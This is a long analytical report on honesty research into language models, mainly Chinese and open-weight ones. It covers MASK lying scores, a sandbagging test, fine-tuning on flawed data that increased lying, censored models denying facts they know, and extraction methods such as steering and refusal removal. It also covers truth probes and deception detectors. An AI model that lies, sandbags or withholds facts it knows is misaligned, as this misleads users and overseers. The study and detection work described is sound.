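The government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested Chinese models for lying. Its researchers ran MASK on 21 models for the first edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025). The table shows some of the results as percentages.

| Model | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025 version) | 45.2 | 67.4 |
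| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 48.0 | 69.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 48.1 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 52.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3 32B, without reasoning | 45.3 | 71.7 |
| QwQ 32B (Qwen) | 64.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 70.6 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 50.9 | 77.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 69.0 | 86.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | 74.2 | 80.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without reasoning | 93.5 | 85.4 |

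The formula printed in the report leaves out evasive answers, but the scores seem to count them as honest. For Llama 3.1 405B, the original MASK results would give about 44% under the printed formula and 72% if everything except a lie counts as honest. The laboratory reports 70.6%, so its scores are probably the share of questions on which a model did not lie.

On that reading, R1-0528 lied on about 52% of the questions, while *The MASK Benchmark* reports 42.9% for the original R1. The update that DeepSeek advertised for hallucinating less may therefore have lied more. But the two figures come from separate runs, and the rate for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5% to 43.8% between them, so a nine-point gap is weak evidence. The comparison gives no reason to think that hallucinating less also made the model more honest.

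The laboratory's interpretation goes further than its data in places. Its researchers write that reasoning may help models deceive in more sophisticated ways, and cite Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored lower when it reasoned first. But Qwen3 32B scored higher when it reasoned first. They also report that about 83% of the models lied under pressure. Every model in their table lied on at least 6% of the questions, so the 83% must depend on some cut-off.

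Another experiment tested *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. The researchers gave each model 200 multiple-choice questions and told it to aim for a particular score, such as 30%. On targets below a model's normal score, DeepSeek V3 missed by 11 points on average and QwQ 32B by 56. The researchers treat a large miss as the safer result because the model failed to underperform on request. But a model that hits the target is following an instruction, which doesn't show that it would hide its abilities unprompted. The researchers also interpret Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result in opposite ways, once as a heightened tendency to suppress its abilities and once as an example of "minimal sandbagging".

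### How a little bad data makes a model lie

The February 2026 edition summarises the earlier MASK findings and adds a study of where dishonesty comes from. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) took four open models, from Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and Google, and trained them further on flawed answers about mathematics, programming or medicine. Although the answers were not about lying, all four models then lied more on MASK and deceived more on Peking University's DeceptionBench. Subtle errors often had as much effect as severe ones, and sometimes more.

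The researchers then mixed flawed medical answers into a fixed quantity of good general examples, in proportions from 50% down to 1%, and measured lying on the MASK questions whose prompts state the relevant fact. The models lied less when there were fewer flawed examples, but at 1% the dishonesty rate was still about 30 points above the original model's for Alibaba's Qwen3 235B and about 24 points above for ByteDance's Seed-OSS 36B. The baseline is each model before any extra training, so some of the rise could come from the extra training itself. For that reason, the experiment also included a control group with no flawed data.

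Training on flattery had a similar effect. A model trained on conversations that biased users had rated highly lied more than one trained on conversations that ordinary users had rated highly. The gap was widest when the models were trained to imitate the conversations, and narrower when they learned from preferences between good and bad ones.

These results matter most for companies that release open weights. Anyone can retrain such a model on a small set of imperfect examples, so a developer's honesty score applies only to the version it released.

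### Why companies publish less

The best-supported explanation is that companies treat hallucination as a product quality problem. DeepSeek advertised fewer hallucinations as an improvement in R1-0528 and puts factual accuracy under knowledge in its V4 report. Alibaba's test came from the part of the company that runs its shopping sites. Customers notice when a chatbot invents a product feature, but they rarely find out when it tells them something it doesn't believe, so companies have less commercial reason to measure lying.

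Different rules may also be part of the reason Chinese companies publish less on honesty, though nobody has shown this. Neither the Chinese industry pledge nor the technical standard calls for companies to test honesty, whereas xAI measures deception under a risk category from a European code of practice.

Open release could also take the place of a safety report, since outsiders can test a model once they have the weights. The Center for AI Safety and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have both tested DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models. This shows that outsiders can do the work, but not that the companies left it to them because the weights were open. Meta released open weights for years and still published its own research on false statements.

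Truth may also be too politically sensitive for a Chinese company to test in public. A company that reported how often its model says what it believes would invite questions about the subjects on which the law limits its answers. There is no direct evidence that any company has held back for this reason, and honesty research is clearly permitted. The National Natural Science Foundation of China, a government body, partly funded *Alignment for Honesty*, and a state-backed laboratory published DeepSeek's poor scores for lying. But Yang and colleagues asked about trivia and scientific papers, on which a true answer seldom causes political trouble.

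## Do Chinese models know the facts they withhold?

Some Chinese models know facts that they deny or leave out. When users ask Alibaba's Qwen3 models about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the models often make false claims, but sometimes they get the same facts right. They answer correctly more often after training or prompting that never mentions China.

### Ignorance, silence and lies

Liu Xiaobo was a Chinese writer who called for an end to one-party rule and won the Nobel Peace Prize while in prison. A model whose training text never mentioned him cannot say who he was, and it is honest if it admits that it doesn't know. A model that knows the facts is lying if it denies them. If it declines to discuss him, it withholds information from the user without stating anything false.

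A model that hides facts can give the same kind of answer as one that lacks them. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) report that one Chinese model, when asked about Liu, answered that he was a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. The model may have been hiding the facts, or it may have lacked them and made something up.

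The MASK benchmark would not settle this question, because it treats a model's answers to neutral questions as its beliefs. If post-training has taught a model to deny a fact whenever asked, the model will also deny it in answer to neutral questions, and MASK will record the denial as sincere. The MASK scores for DeepSeek and Qwen therefore probably miss this kind of falsehood.

### How the Qwen3 test worked

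In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) looked for facts that Chinese models had learned but did not normally give. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 subjects: COVID, the Dalai Lama, the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, the Great Leap Forward, Hong Kong, Liu Xiaobo, Taiwan, Tiananmen Square, Tibet, the Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim minority), Xi Jinping, and Xinjiang, the region where most Uyghurs live.

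Qwen3-32B answered all 960 questions five times. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, using ten to adjust their methods and 90 for the test. Because a refusal scored 50 out of 100 and a fabricated answer scored close to zero, the final set favours questions the model answers falsely over those it always refuses. The results therefore describe some of the worst cases, not typical questions about China.

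To decide what was true, the researchers took 20 answers to each question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and split them into single facts. They kept the more than 1,500 that appeared at least three times and that Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged correct. Most of the examples they print are easy to verify, such as the fact that Falun Gong's founder settled in the United States. Others are closer to judgements, such as the claim that the lack of a transparent investigation into a 2019 police operation in a Hong Kong metro station deepened public suspicion. The test of truth therefore depends on two American models, which matters more for claims like that one than for dates and arrests.

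Each Chinese model then answered every question ten times. Gemini 3 Flash checked whether each answer was a complete refusal. If not, it scored the answer's accuracy and completeness from 0 to 100 and marked each reference fact as stated, missing or contradicted. The researchers count a contradicted fact as a lie.

They also pooled the ten answers to see how much someone could learn by asking repeatedly. For example, if four answers state a fact and two contradict it, the pooled result counts as stating the fact, and if the numbers are reversed, it counts as a lie.

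### What made the models more truthful

When asked in the ordinary way, Qwen3-32B scored 42.8 for honesty and refused 6.4% of the time. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a smaller model that also accepts images, scored 17.2 and refused 17.6% of the time. GPT-4.1 mini scored 94.0, but it had an advantage because the reference facts came from its own answers. Letting Qwen3-32B reason before answering made almost no difference.

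Casademunt and colleagues then tried several ways of drawing out the missing facts:

- **Instruction.** A system prompt told the model to be honest, or to act as a neutral encyclopedia.
- **Honesty training.** The researchers trained the model further on honest answers and admissions of deception, none of them about China.
- **Steering.** They compared the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes) when told to be accurate and when told to be inaccurate, then added the difference while it answered.
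- **Refusal removal.** They used modified copies of the models from which someone had deleted the internal signal most closely linked to refusing.
- **Examples.** They placed 16 of the model's own correct answers to unrelated questions before the new question.
- **Plain text.** They had the model continue a document instead of replying as a chat assistant.

The table gives the results for single answers as percentages.

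| Method | 32B: facts stated | 32B: answers with a lie | 8B: facts stated | 8B: answers with a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 44.9 | 36.6 | 14.1 | 45.4 |
| Instruction | 57.2 | 35.2 | 17.3 | 36.2 |
| Honesty training | 55.4 | 32.9 | 52.3 | 37.0 |
| Steering | 61.8 | 24.8 | 23.0 | 46.4 |
| Refusal removal | 61.2 | 23.4 | 24.5 | 57.8 |
| Examples | 72.3 | 20.7 | 33.7 | 48.4 |
| Plain text | 53.5 | 16.9 | 29.2 | 29.4 |
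| GPT-4.1 mini, ordinary question | 82.0 | 3.9 | 82.0 | 3.9 |

Telling Qwen3-32B to be honest made it state more facts but hardly reduced its lies. The smaller model lied less after the instruction, but its refusal rate doubled to 35.4%, so it mostly refused where it had previously lied. After refusal removal, the smaller model almost stopped refusing, but the share of its answers with a lie rose by 12 points. A developer who measures only refusals could therefore make a model look less censored while it misleads people more often.

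Honesty training gives the clearest evidence of hidden knowledge. The share of facts stated in the smaller model's ten pooled answers rose from 26.5% to 73.2% after this training. The training data did not mention the sensitive subjects, so the model must have learned those facts earlier.

Putting random conversations before the question also improved the answers, as did further training on ordinary instructions. The improvements therefore do not show that the methods made the models care about honesty. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that some methods work by disrupting the censorship training. Training on the same ordinary instructions with answers written by a DeepSeek model lowered the honesty scores. No method removed all the lies, and some of the remaining errors may come from real gaps in knowledge.

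Two of the methods also worked on much larger models. The next table shows the percentage of facts stated in the ten pooled answers.

| Model | Ordinary question | Examples | Plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.1 | 92.0 | 86.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3 | 87.4 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5 | 67.2 | 80.5 |

DeepSeek advertised R1-0528 as a version that hallucinates less. In the ordinary setting, its answers never mentioned about half of the facts and contradicted about a quarter. After seeing the examples, it stated most of the facts, so ignorance explains little of its original performance.

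### Can the models recognise their own falsehoods?

If a model has the facts, it should be able to identify its own false answers. Casademunt and colleagues showed each Qwen3 model its earlier answers as if another model had written them, and asked whether they were accurate. Separately, they asked the model directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate or biased. They also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, on 306 pairs of identical statements in which only the instruction to be truthful or untruthful differed.

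| Test | 32B: false answers flagged | 32B: true answers flagged | 8B: false answers flagged | 8B: true answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging "another model's" answer | 80.9% | 8.3% | 95.5% | 29.0% |
| Admitting its own error | 77.6% | 27.0% | 20.5% | 51.6% |
| Probe | 85.7% | 43.0% | 68.7% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 89.8% | 6.1% | 99.1% | 6.5% |

Qwen3-32B was nearly as good a judge of its answers as GPT-4.1 mini, as long as it did not have to admit they were its own. The smaller model was also a fair judge, but when asked to admit its errors, it called true answers errors more often than false ones. The test left out partly right answers, which makes the task easier than it would be in practice, but the researchers got similar results when they sorted the answers in other ways.

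In the plain-text results, Qwen3-32B often presented false claims as what a censored AI would say, and true ones as the answer of an unbiased AI. It could tell the official Chinese account from the foreign one and identify which was accurate. This partly answers the objection that the models hold no view of their own, and may have learned both accounts and repeat whichever one the context brings out. The denials are dishonest in the limited sense that they contradict what the model can recognise as true, but the results do not show that it intended to deceive.

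### How Chinese models compare with others

Jennifer Pan of Stanford University and Xu Xu of Princeton University asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases 100 times each. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked and events that China had censored on social media. When prompted in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and Zhipu's ChatGLM 10%. The five Llama and GPT models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

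Pan and Xu also counted answers that missed the essential facts altogether. DeepSeek gave them about 22% of the time and BaiChuan about 8%, while the non-Chinese models ranged from 6% to 10%. BaiChuan mostly did not answer, whereas DeepSeek often gave no answer and often gave a wrong one. Some wrong answers invented facts, as with Liu Xiaobo, while others disputed the question or left out the main point. One model described China's internet controls as lawful management that creates "a clean space", without mentioning the blocking of foreign websites.

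Most of these models date from 2023, and only DeepSeek and GPT-4o are from 2025. The refusal figures are more reliable than the accuracy scores, because the keyword method for finding refusals agreed with human and model judgements more than 90% of the time, while the accuracy scores agreed with human judges 83% of the time.

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested newer models. Its September 2025 evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. The rates were low, however. DeepSeek V3.1 went along with such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025).

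CAISI belongs to a rival government, and it chose both the questions and the list of party narratives. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". These are reasons to treat the size of the gap with caution, but Pan and Xu independently found a gap in the same direction. The CAISI score measures agreement with the party's claims, so a model that refused to answer would presumably do well on it.

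In December 2025 CAISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI had expanded the set of questions, so these figures cannot be compared with those for DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI has not published a censorship score for the newest flagship models. Its 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 do not include one, and its joint evaluation of Kimi K3 with the UK's AI Security Institute is about cyberattacks.

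### Does the language of the question matter?

CAISI's results suggest that a user can get better answers by switching to English, and Kimi K2 Thinking repeated even fewer party claims in Spanish and Arabic. Pan and Xu found a smaller effect. The models they tested refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models. *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three Chinese chatbots on about 30 topics and found nearly identical answers in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin.

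One likely reason for the disagreement is that CAISI ran downloaded models, while a company's chatbot may add filters that work in any language. The choice of models and questions may also matter. Asking in English does not guarantee an honest answer. When Casademunt and colleagues questioned DeepSeek-R1-0528 in English, more than a third of its ordinary answers contained a lie.

### Where the behaviour comes from

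A Chinese model can fail to give a fact for three reasons, each of which leaves different evidence. Its training text may have lacked the fact, post-training may have taught the model to avoid it, or a filter in the company's service may have blocked it.

Prompting brought the facts out of Qwen3 and DeepSeek, which it could not have done if missing data were the main cause. Pan and Xu also found a smaller gap between Chinese and other models on 30 less sensitive questions, on which China allows some public discussion. This suggests that poor technology or a general lack of knowledge cannot explain the gap. Missing data probably still plays a part, since decades of censorship have removed information about many protests from the Chinese internet.

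The Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) asked the models about politics in other countries. On sensitive topics such as human rights, Kimi switched to official Chinese messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter. This is another sign that training has taught the models to react to topics, since a shortage of facts about China would not make a model talk about China when asked about another country. DeepSeek also refused Pan and Xu's request for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

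The timing is weak evidence that regulation made the models refuse more. ChatGLM, which refused least often, was the only Chinese model in Pan and Xu's study that predated the rules of August 2023. But its academic origins may also explain the difference, and Pan and Xu stress that they have not shown that the rules caused the censorship.

Downloaded weights do not include a company's filters, so any censorship that remains must come from the model itself. CAISI's tests found a good deal of it. The online services of Baidu, DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao add filters that can block a question, a search or an answer. Sometimes the model produces a truthful, nearly complete answer and the service sends it to the user's device, but the company keeps the browser from displaying it.

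Pan and Xu saw the effects of filtering in Ernie Bot, which could suggest changing the subject and then erase the conversation. They did not measure how often this happened. A clean comparison would ask the same version of a model the same questions online and on the researchers' own computers, but neither Pan and Xu nor CAISI did this.

Developers who adapt a Chinese model may inherit its censorship. In tests for the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, they struggled to remove the party's guidance from such models. By contrast, *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a model trained on the output of a DeepSeek model. The DeepSeek model denied that there was any evidence of Uyghur detention camps, but the new model said the evidence showed that the state had held Uyghurs in them. This does not prove that DeepSeek's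 model contained the fact. Casademunt and colleagues found fewer falsehoods in a Llama model trained in the same way, and suggest that its truthful answers may come from Llama.

### Do Western models do the same?

Western models refuse questions about Chinese politics far less often than Chinese models do, but Chinese censorship may still affect them. Fortune (2026) describes a *Nature* paper that identified more than three million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open dataset for training language models, as part of a study of China's media. The evidence suggests that China's information controls may influence models built elsewhere, but it does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated those models. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* also found signs of censorship in every model it tested.

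None of this shows whether Western models hide facts about subjects that are awkward for their own makers or governments. Pan and Xu asked only about China. Casademunt and colleagues took their reference facts from GPT-4.1 mini, so their test could not detect that model's own omissions. Anthropic reports that Claude scored 94% on the company's own test of political even-handedness, but that test does not measure whether Claude withholds facts.

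The closest Western parallel is Grok's short-lived instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation, but that came from a prompt, not from training. To find out whether post-training has taught a Western model to deny something it knows, researchers would need to run the same kind of test with questions about Western subjects and reference facts from outside the model's country.

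## How much outside honesty research depends on Llama and Qwen?

Outside researchers depend heavily on Llama and Qwen when they study how a model handles truth internally. For example, Casademunt and colleagues could extract hidden facts from Qwen3 because they had copies to steer and retrain. Llama was the usual choice at first, but by 2026 researchers were using Qwen more.

### What a downloaded model allows

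Someone who uses a model through its developer's interface sends it text and receives text back. Someone who has the weights can also read the model's activations, change them while it writes, and retrain it on any data. Some companies, including OpenAI, sell retraining through their interfaces, but their customers cannot inspect the retrained model's internals.

A downloaded copy also stays the same. Another team can repeat an experiment on it years later, whereas developers often update or withdraw the models behind their interfaces.

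### How a truth probe works

A *linear probe* is a simple formula that predicts a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built such probes for Meta's Llama 2 models. Their simplest method has four steps.

1. **Write the statements.** The researchers write simple sentences and label them, such as "The city of Paris is in France" (true) and "The city of Chicago is in Canada" (false).
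2. **Record the activations.** The model reads each sentence, and the researchers save its activations at one layer of the network, over the final full stop. In the 13-billion-parameter model, that gives 5,120 numbers per sentence.
3. **Subtract the averages.** They average the numbers for the true sentences and for the false ones. The difference, θ, is the direction in which truth seems to lie.
4. **Score a new statement.** They compare its activations, x, with θ.

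θ = average(true) − average(false)

score = σ(θ · (x − m))

Here m is the average over all the sentences, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose each sentence gave only two numbers, averaging (4, 2) for true sentences and (2, 3) for false ones. Then θ is (2, −1) and m is (3, 2.5). A new sentence, "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'", gives (3.5, 1.5). Subtracting m leaves (0.5, −1). Multiplying each number by the matching number in θ and adding the results gives 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−1) = 2. The score is σ(2), about 0.88, so the probe labels the sentence true.

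The important test is whether probes work on a subject they weren't trained on. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary.

A truth probe might only be detecting how likely a sentence is. Marks and Tegmark checked this with negations. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest Llama 2 model rates "France" the most probable country, so the false sentence is also the more likely one. Probes trained to separate likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance at telling true from false on some sets of statements, so the truth probes were detecting something other than likelihood.

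The researchers also added θ to the model's activations while it read a false statement, then had it label the statement true or false. A score of 0 means that the change had no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled the false statement true as confidently as it would a true one. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85. A probe fitted by logistic regression, a standard method, scored 0.33, although it classified statements about as accurately. An accurate probe can therefore detect a signal that the model barely uses.

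Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their probes cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed", because they used only uncontroversial statements. They also did not study deception. A probe might show that a model treats "asbestos causes cancer" as true, but to detect deception a researcher would still have to compare that with the model's answer to a customer.

### Early steering experiments on LLaMA

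A few months earlier, a Harvard group had used probes to make the original LLaMA more truthful. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained a separate probe on each of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. They used 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions. The best probe judged 83.3% of the held-out pairs correctly, and the probes were about 40 points more accurate than the model's own answers.

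To close the gap, the group selected the heads with the most accurate probes and shifted their activations at every token:

new activation = old activation + α × s × θ

Here s is how much the activations normally vary along θ, and α sets the strength of the push. Pushing the activations this way raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. The group also scored how informative the answers were, to avoid rewarding refusals, and found a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness. The gains were smaller on three other tests, which suggests that part of the improvement was specific to misconceptions.

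Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) tested Llama 2 Chat on TruthfulQA in *Representation Engineering*. The smallest version scored 31.0% and the largest 29.9% under the usual method, which takes the answer the model rates most probable. When the researchers instead read the answer from a truth direction in the activations, the scores rose to as much as 58.9% and 69.8%. They conclude that the larger model has a better idea of the truth but often gives answers that contradict it, which they call dishonesty. That is a strong word, because a popular misconception may be probable text just because people often repeat it.

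The same group found a direction for honesty by instructing models to answer honestly or dishonestly. The direction distinguished the two kinds of answer with more than 90% accuracy on new examples. But the detector built from it also reacted when a model was only considering a lie, as in "too high that it would raise suspicion", so it may respond to the subject of lying as well as to lies.

These groups needed a capable model whose activations they could read, and LLaMA was the obvious choice in 2023. It also came in several sizes, so Marks and Tegmark could show that truth directions became more general as models grew.

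### Lie detectors and retraining since 2025

In February 2025 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, published *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. The researchers trained the probes on Llama 3.3 70B, probably because it was large enough to act out complicated scenarios and still open to inspection. When set to raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies in tests that included hiding insider trading. The researchers still judged them too weak to be a robust defence.

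*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) tested probes that tried to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones in Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. The probes did no better than chance on the smallest models, but they were 70% to 80% accurate on models above 7 billion parameters and more than 90% accurate on versions trained to reason. The paper also found 20 separate directions that encoded deception in a small Qwen model and nearly 100 in a larger one, so removing one "lying direction" would probably not make a model honest.

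*Liars' Bench*, from November 2025, gave lie detectors a harder test, with 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Using models from several developers reduces the risk that a detector works only on one company's models. Existing detectors consistently missed some kinds of lie, especially those that nobody could identify from the conversation alone.

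Other researchers have used the open weights to retrain models. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o, which gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, and weaker in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The Qwen model suited the experiment because it was a strong open programming model. Liu and colleagues later found that training open models on flawed answers also made them more likely to lie.

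*Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked for directions in the activations of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B that were linked to malice, sycophancy and hallucination. The further retraining moved a model along one of these directions, the more strongly it tended to show the trait afterwards, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.97. Repeating the retraining many times takes little compute with models this small.

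*HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for predicting whether an answer will be wrong before the model writes it. The researchers trained a probe at every layer and averaged the results. They tested the method on two Llama models, three Qwen2.5 models and one from the French company Mistral. It had the highest AUROC in 23 of 24 combinations of model and test. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a false example a higher score than a true one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The method detects likely errors, but not whether the model is lying.

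### Counting the models

The table shows the main open models used in ten well-known or recent studies of probing, steering and retraining. Only *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of deception by AI agents, relied on neither Llama nor Qwen. It probed GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model from Zhipu. The ten studies are not a random sample, so they can't show what percentage of the field relies on Llama or Qwen.

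| Study | Year | Llama family | Qwen | Main use of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 2023 | Yes | No | Read and change activations |
| Marks and Tegmark | 2023 | Yes | No | Read and change activations |
| Zou and colleagues | 2023 | Yes | No | Read and change activations |
| Apollo Research | 2025 | Yes | No | Read activations |
| *Emergent Misalignment* | 2025 | No | Yes | Retrain |
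| *Persona Vectors* | 2025 | Yes | Yes | Read, change and retrain |
| Boxo and colleagues | 2025 | Yes | Yes | Read activations |
| *Liars' Bench* | 2025 | Yes | Yes | Read activations |
| Guo and colleagues | 2026 | Yes | Yes | Read activations |
| *AgentDecept* | 2026 | No | No | Read activations |

Llama appears in eight of the ten. Qwen appears in five, all of them since 2025.

Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, covers all the sciences and does not report honesty research separately. Dunivin searched 21 million articles and found 157,446 that used language models between January 2023 and June 2026. Among papers from 2026 that used several model families, 62.1% included Qwen and 41.3% included Llama. Llama's share had been 58.7% in 2024. An earlier paper, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), ranked Llama first.

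Where researchers work affects which model they choose. Dunivin estimates that, among 2026 papers that used a single model family, 37.1% of those with a Chinese institutional affiliation used a Chinese open model, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China.

### Do the findings apply to closed models?

Some findings from open models also hold in closed ones. Betley and colleagues found the same effect in one model of each kind, though its size differed greatly. *Position* (2025), which argues that laboratories should have to release small versions of their models, reports that several methods for red-teaming, defending against jailbreaks and studying models were developed on LLaMA derivatives and later applied to closed models. It does not report this for honesty research in particular.

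Results can depend on model size. A researcher who had tested only the smallest models in *Caught in the Act* would have concluded that probes cannot detect deception. The trend with size suggests that probes might work even better on the largest closed models, but outsiders cannot confirm this without access to those models' activations.

*AgentDecept* tried a way around the problem. The researchers fed GLM-4.7-Flash the records of tasks that Google's closed Gemini had carried out, then read GLM's activations with a probe. For falsified reports, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.979. But when they set it to raise a false alarm on 1% of neutral turns, it caught only 18.9% of the records that contained a falsification. Even at that setting, an agent that worked honestly for 100 turns would trigger about one false alarm on average. The probe would also probably miss a lie that leaves no trace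 in the text, because it reads GLM's activations as GLM processes Gemini's text, not Gemini's own activations.

### The licences and the future supply

Meta released Llama under its own licence, which requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission. Llama 4's terms also exclude people and companies based in the European Union from the licence, which is a more serious obstacle for researchers. Alibaba has released most of its open Qwen models under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and share them. Researchers can keep using the copies they already have, so the uncertainty is about newer models.

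| Model | Date in 2026 | Parameters | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Muse Spark | April | Not published at launch | Closed |
| Meta's Muse Glimmer | 10 August | 30 billion | Open, Apache 2.0 |
| Meta's Muse Spark Open | 15 October | 816 billion | Open, Muse Model License |
| Alibaba's Qwen4-Max | 16 November | 2.4 trillion | Closed |
| Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B | 4 December | 35 billion | Open, Apache 2.0 |

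Meta turned to closed models after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) called the August release a partial return to openness. Two months later, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a much larger open model. Meta says the model can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers, which may let some university groups use a very large model. Its licence limits commercial use, but many developers can use it for free.

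Alibaba, by contrast, has kept the weights of its strongest model closed. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) notes that the company had opened earlier Qwen flagships. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reported that smaller versions would follow. The first came within three weeks, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). It has 35 billion parameters, and the recent studies used models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion. The supply of models for probing therefore looks secure for now, but outsiders will not be able to check whether Alibaba's best model hides facts the way Qwen3 does. DeepSeek has also set safety conditions for releasing its most capable weights, according to a TechNode headline from the same day.

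### Does releasing weights count as honesty research?

Meta says open release helps safety work advance across the field, and there is a good case for this. *Position* counts more than 60 peer-reviewed safety studies that used LLaMA derivatives, and no company could have matched that variety of methods alone. Outsiders also investigate subjects that a developer may prefer to avoid. Alibaba has little reason to publish a study of what Qwen hides about Tiananmen Square, but outsiders were able to do one because the model's weights are open.

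The case against is that releasing a model leaves the honesty research to others. Developers usually publish the weights without the training data, so when a model leaves out a fact, researchers have to infer whether it never saw the fact or learned to avoid it. No one is obliged to fix the problems that outsiders find.

Releasing a model's weights is not enough to attract research either. xAI published the weights of Grok 1 in 2024 and Grok 2.5 in 2025, but none of the ten studies in the tally used them. Both models are far larger than the Llama and Qwen models that most researchers study, and Grok 1 was not trained for conversation. Meta and Alibaba contributed more by offering models in a range of sizes that university groups could afford to run.

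Open weights therefore help honesty research, but they aren't evidence that a company's own products are honest. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before releasing it, so a lie detector that works on the open version might not work on the model in Meta's assistant. Meta could help by publishing results from the same honesty tests on both versions.

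## How do the current models compare on the same outside tests?

No outside test ranks Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers on honesty as a whole. Some tests measure how much a model knows and whether it guesses, some measure whether it sticks to a source, and MASK measures whether it lies under pressure. A model can do well on one and badly on another. For example, Meta's Muse Spark scored 89.1% for honesty on MASK in Meta's own run in April 2026, but on an outside knowledge test, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining on about 73% of the questions it failed to get right.

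### What AA-Omniscience counts

Artificial Analysis launched its AA-Omniscience test in November 2025. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Models answer from memory, without a search tool. Another model then marks each answer as correct, incorrect, partly right or not attempted.

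As with Kimi K3's results, the "hallucination rate" leaves out the questions that the model got right:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

net score = right − wrong, per 100 questions

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 9 wrong and declines 31. Its hallucination rate is 9 out of the 40 it didn't answer correctly, or 22.5%, although only 9% of all its replies were wrong. Its net score is 60 minus 9, or 51. A model that got 90 right, got 5 wrong and declined 5 would mislead people less often, but its hallucination rate would be 50%. The rate measures how readily a model guesses when it lacks the right answer, so it reflects abstention more than factuality.

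### How Grok took the lead and lost it

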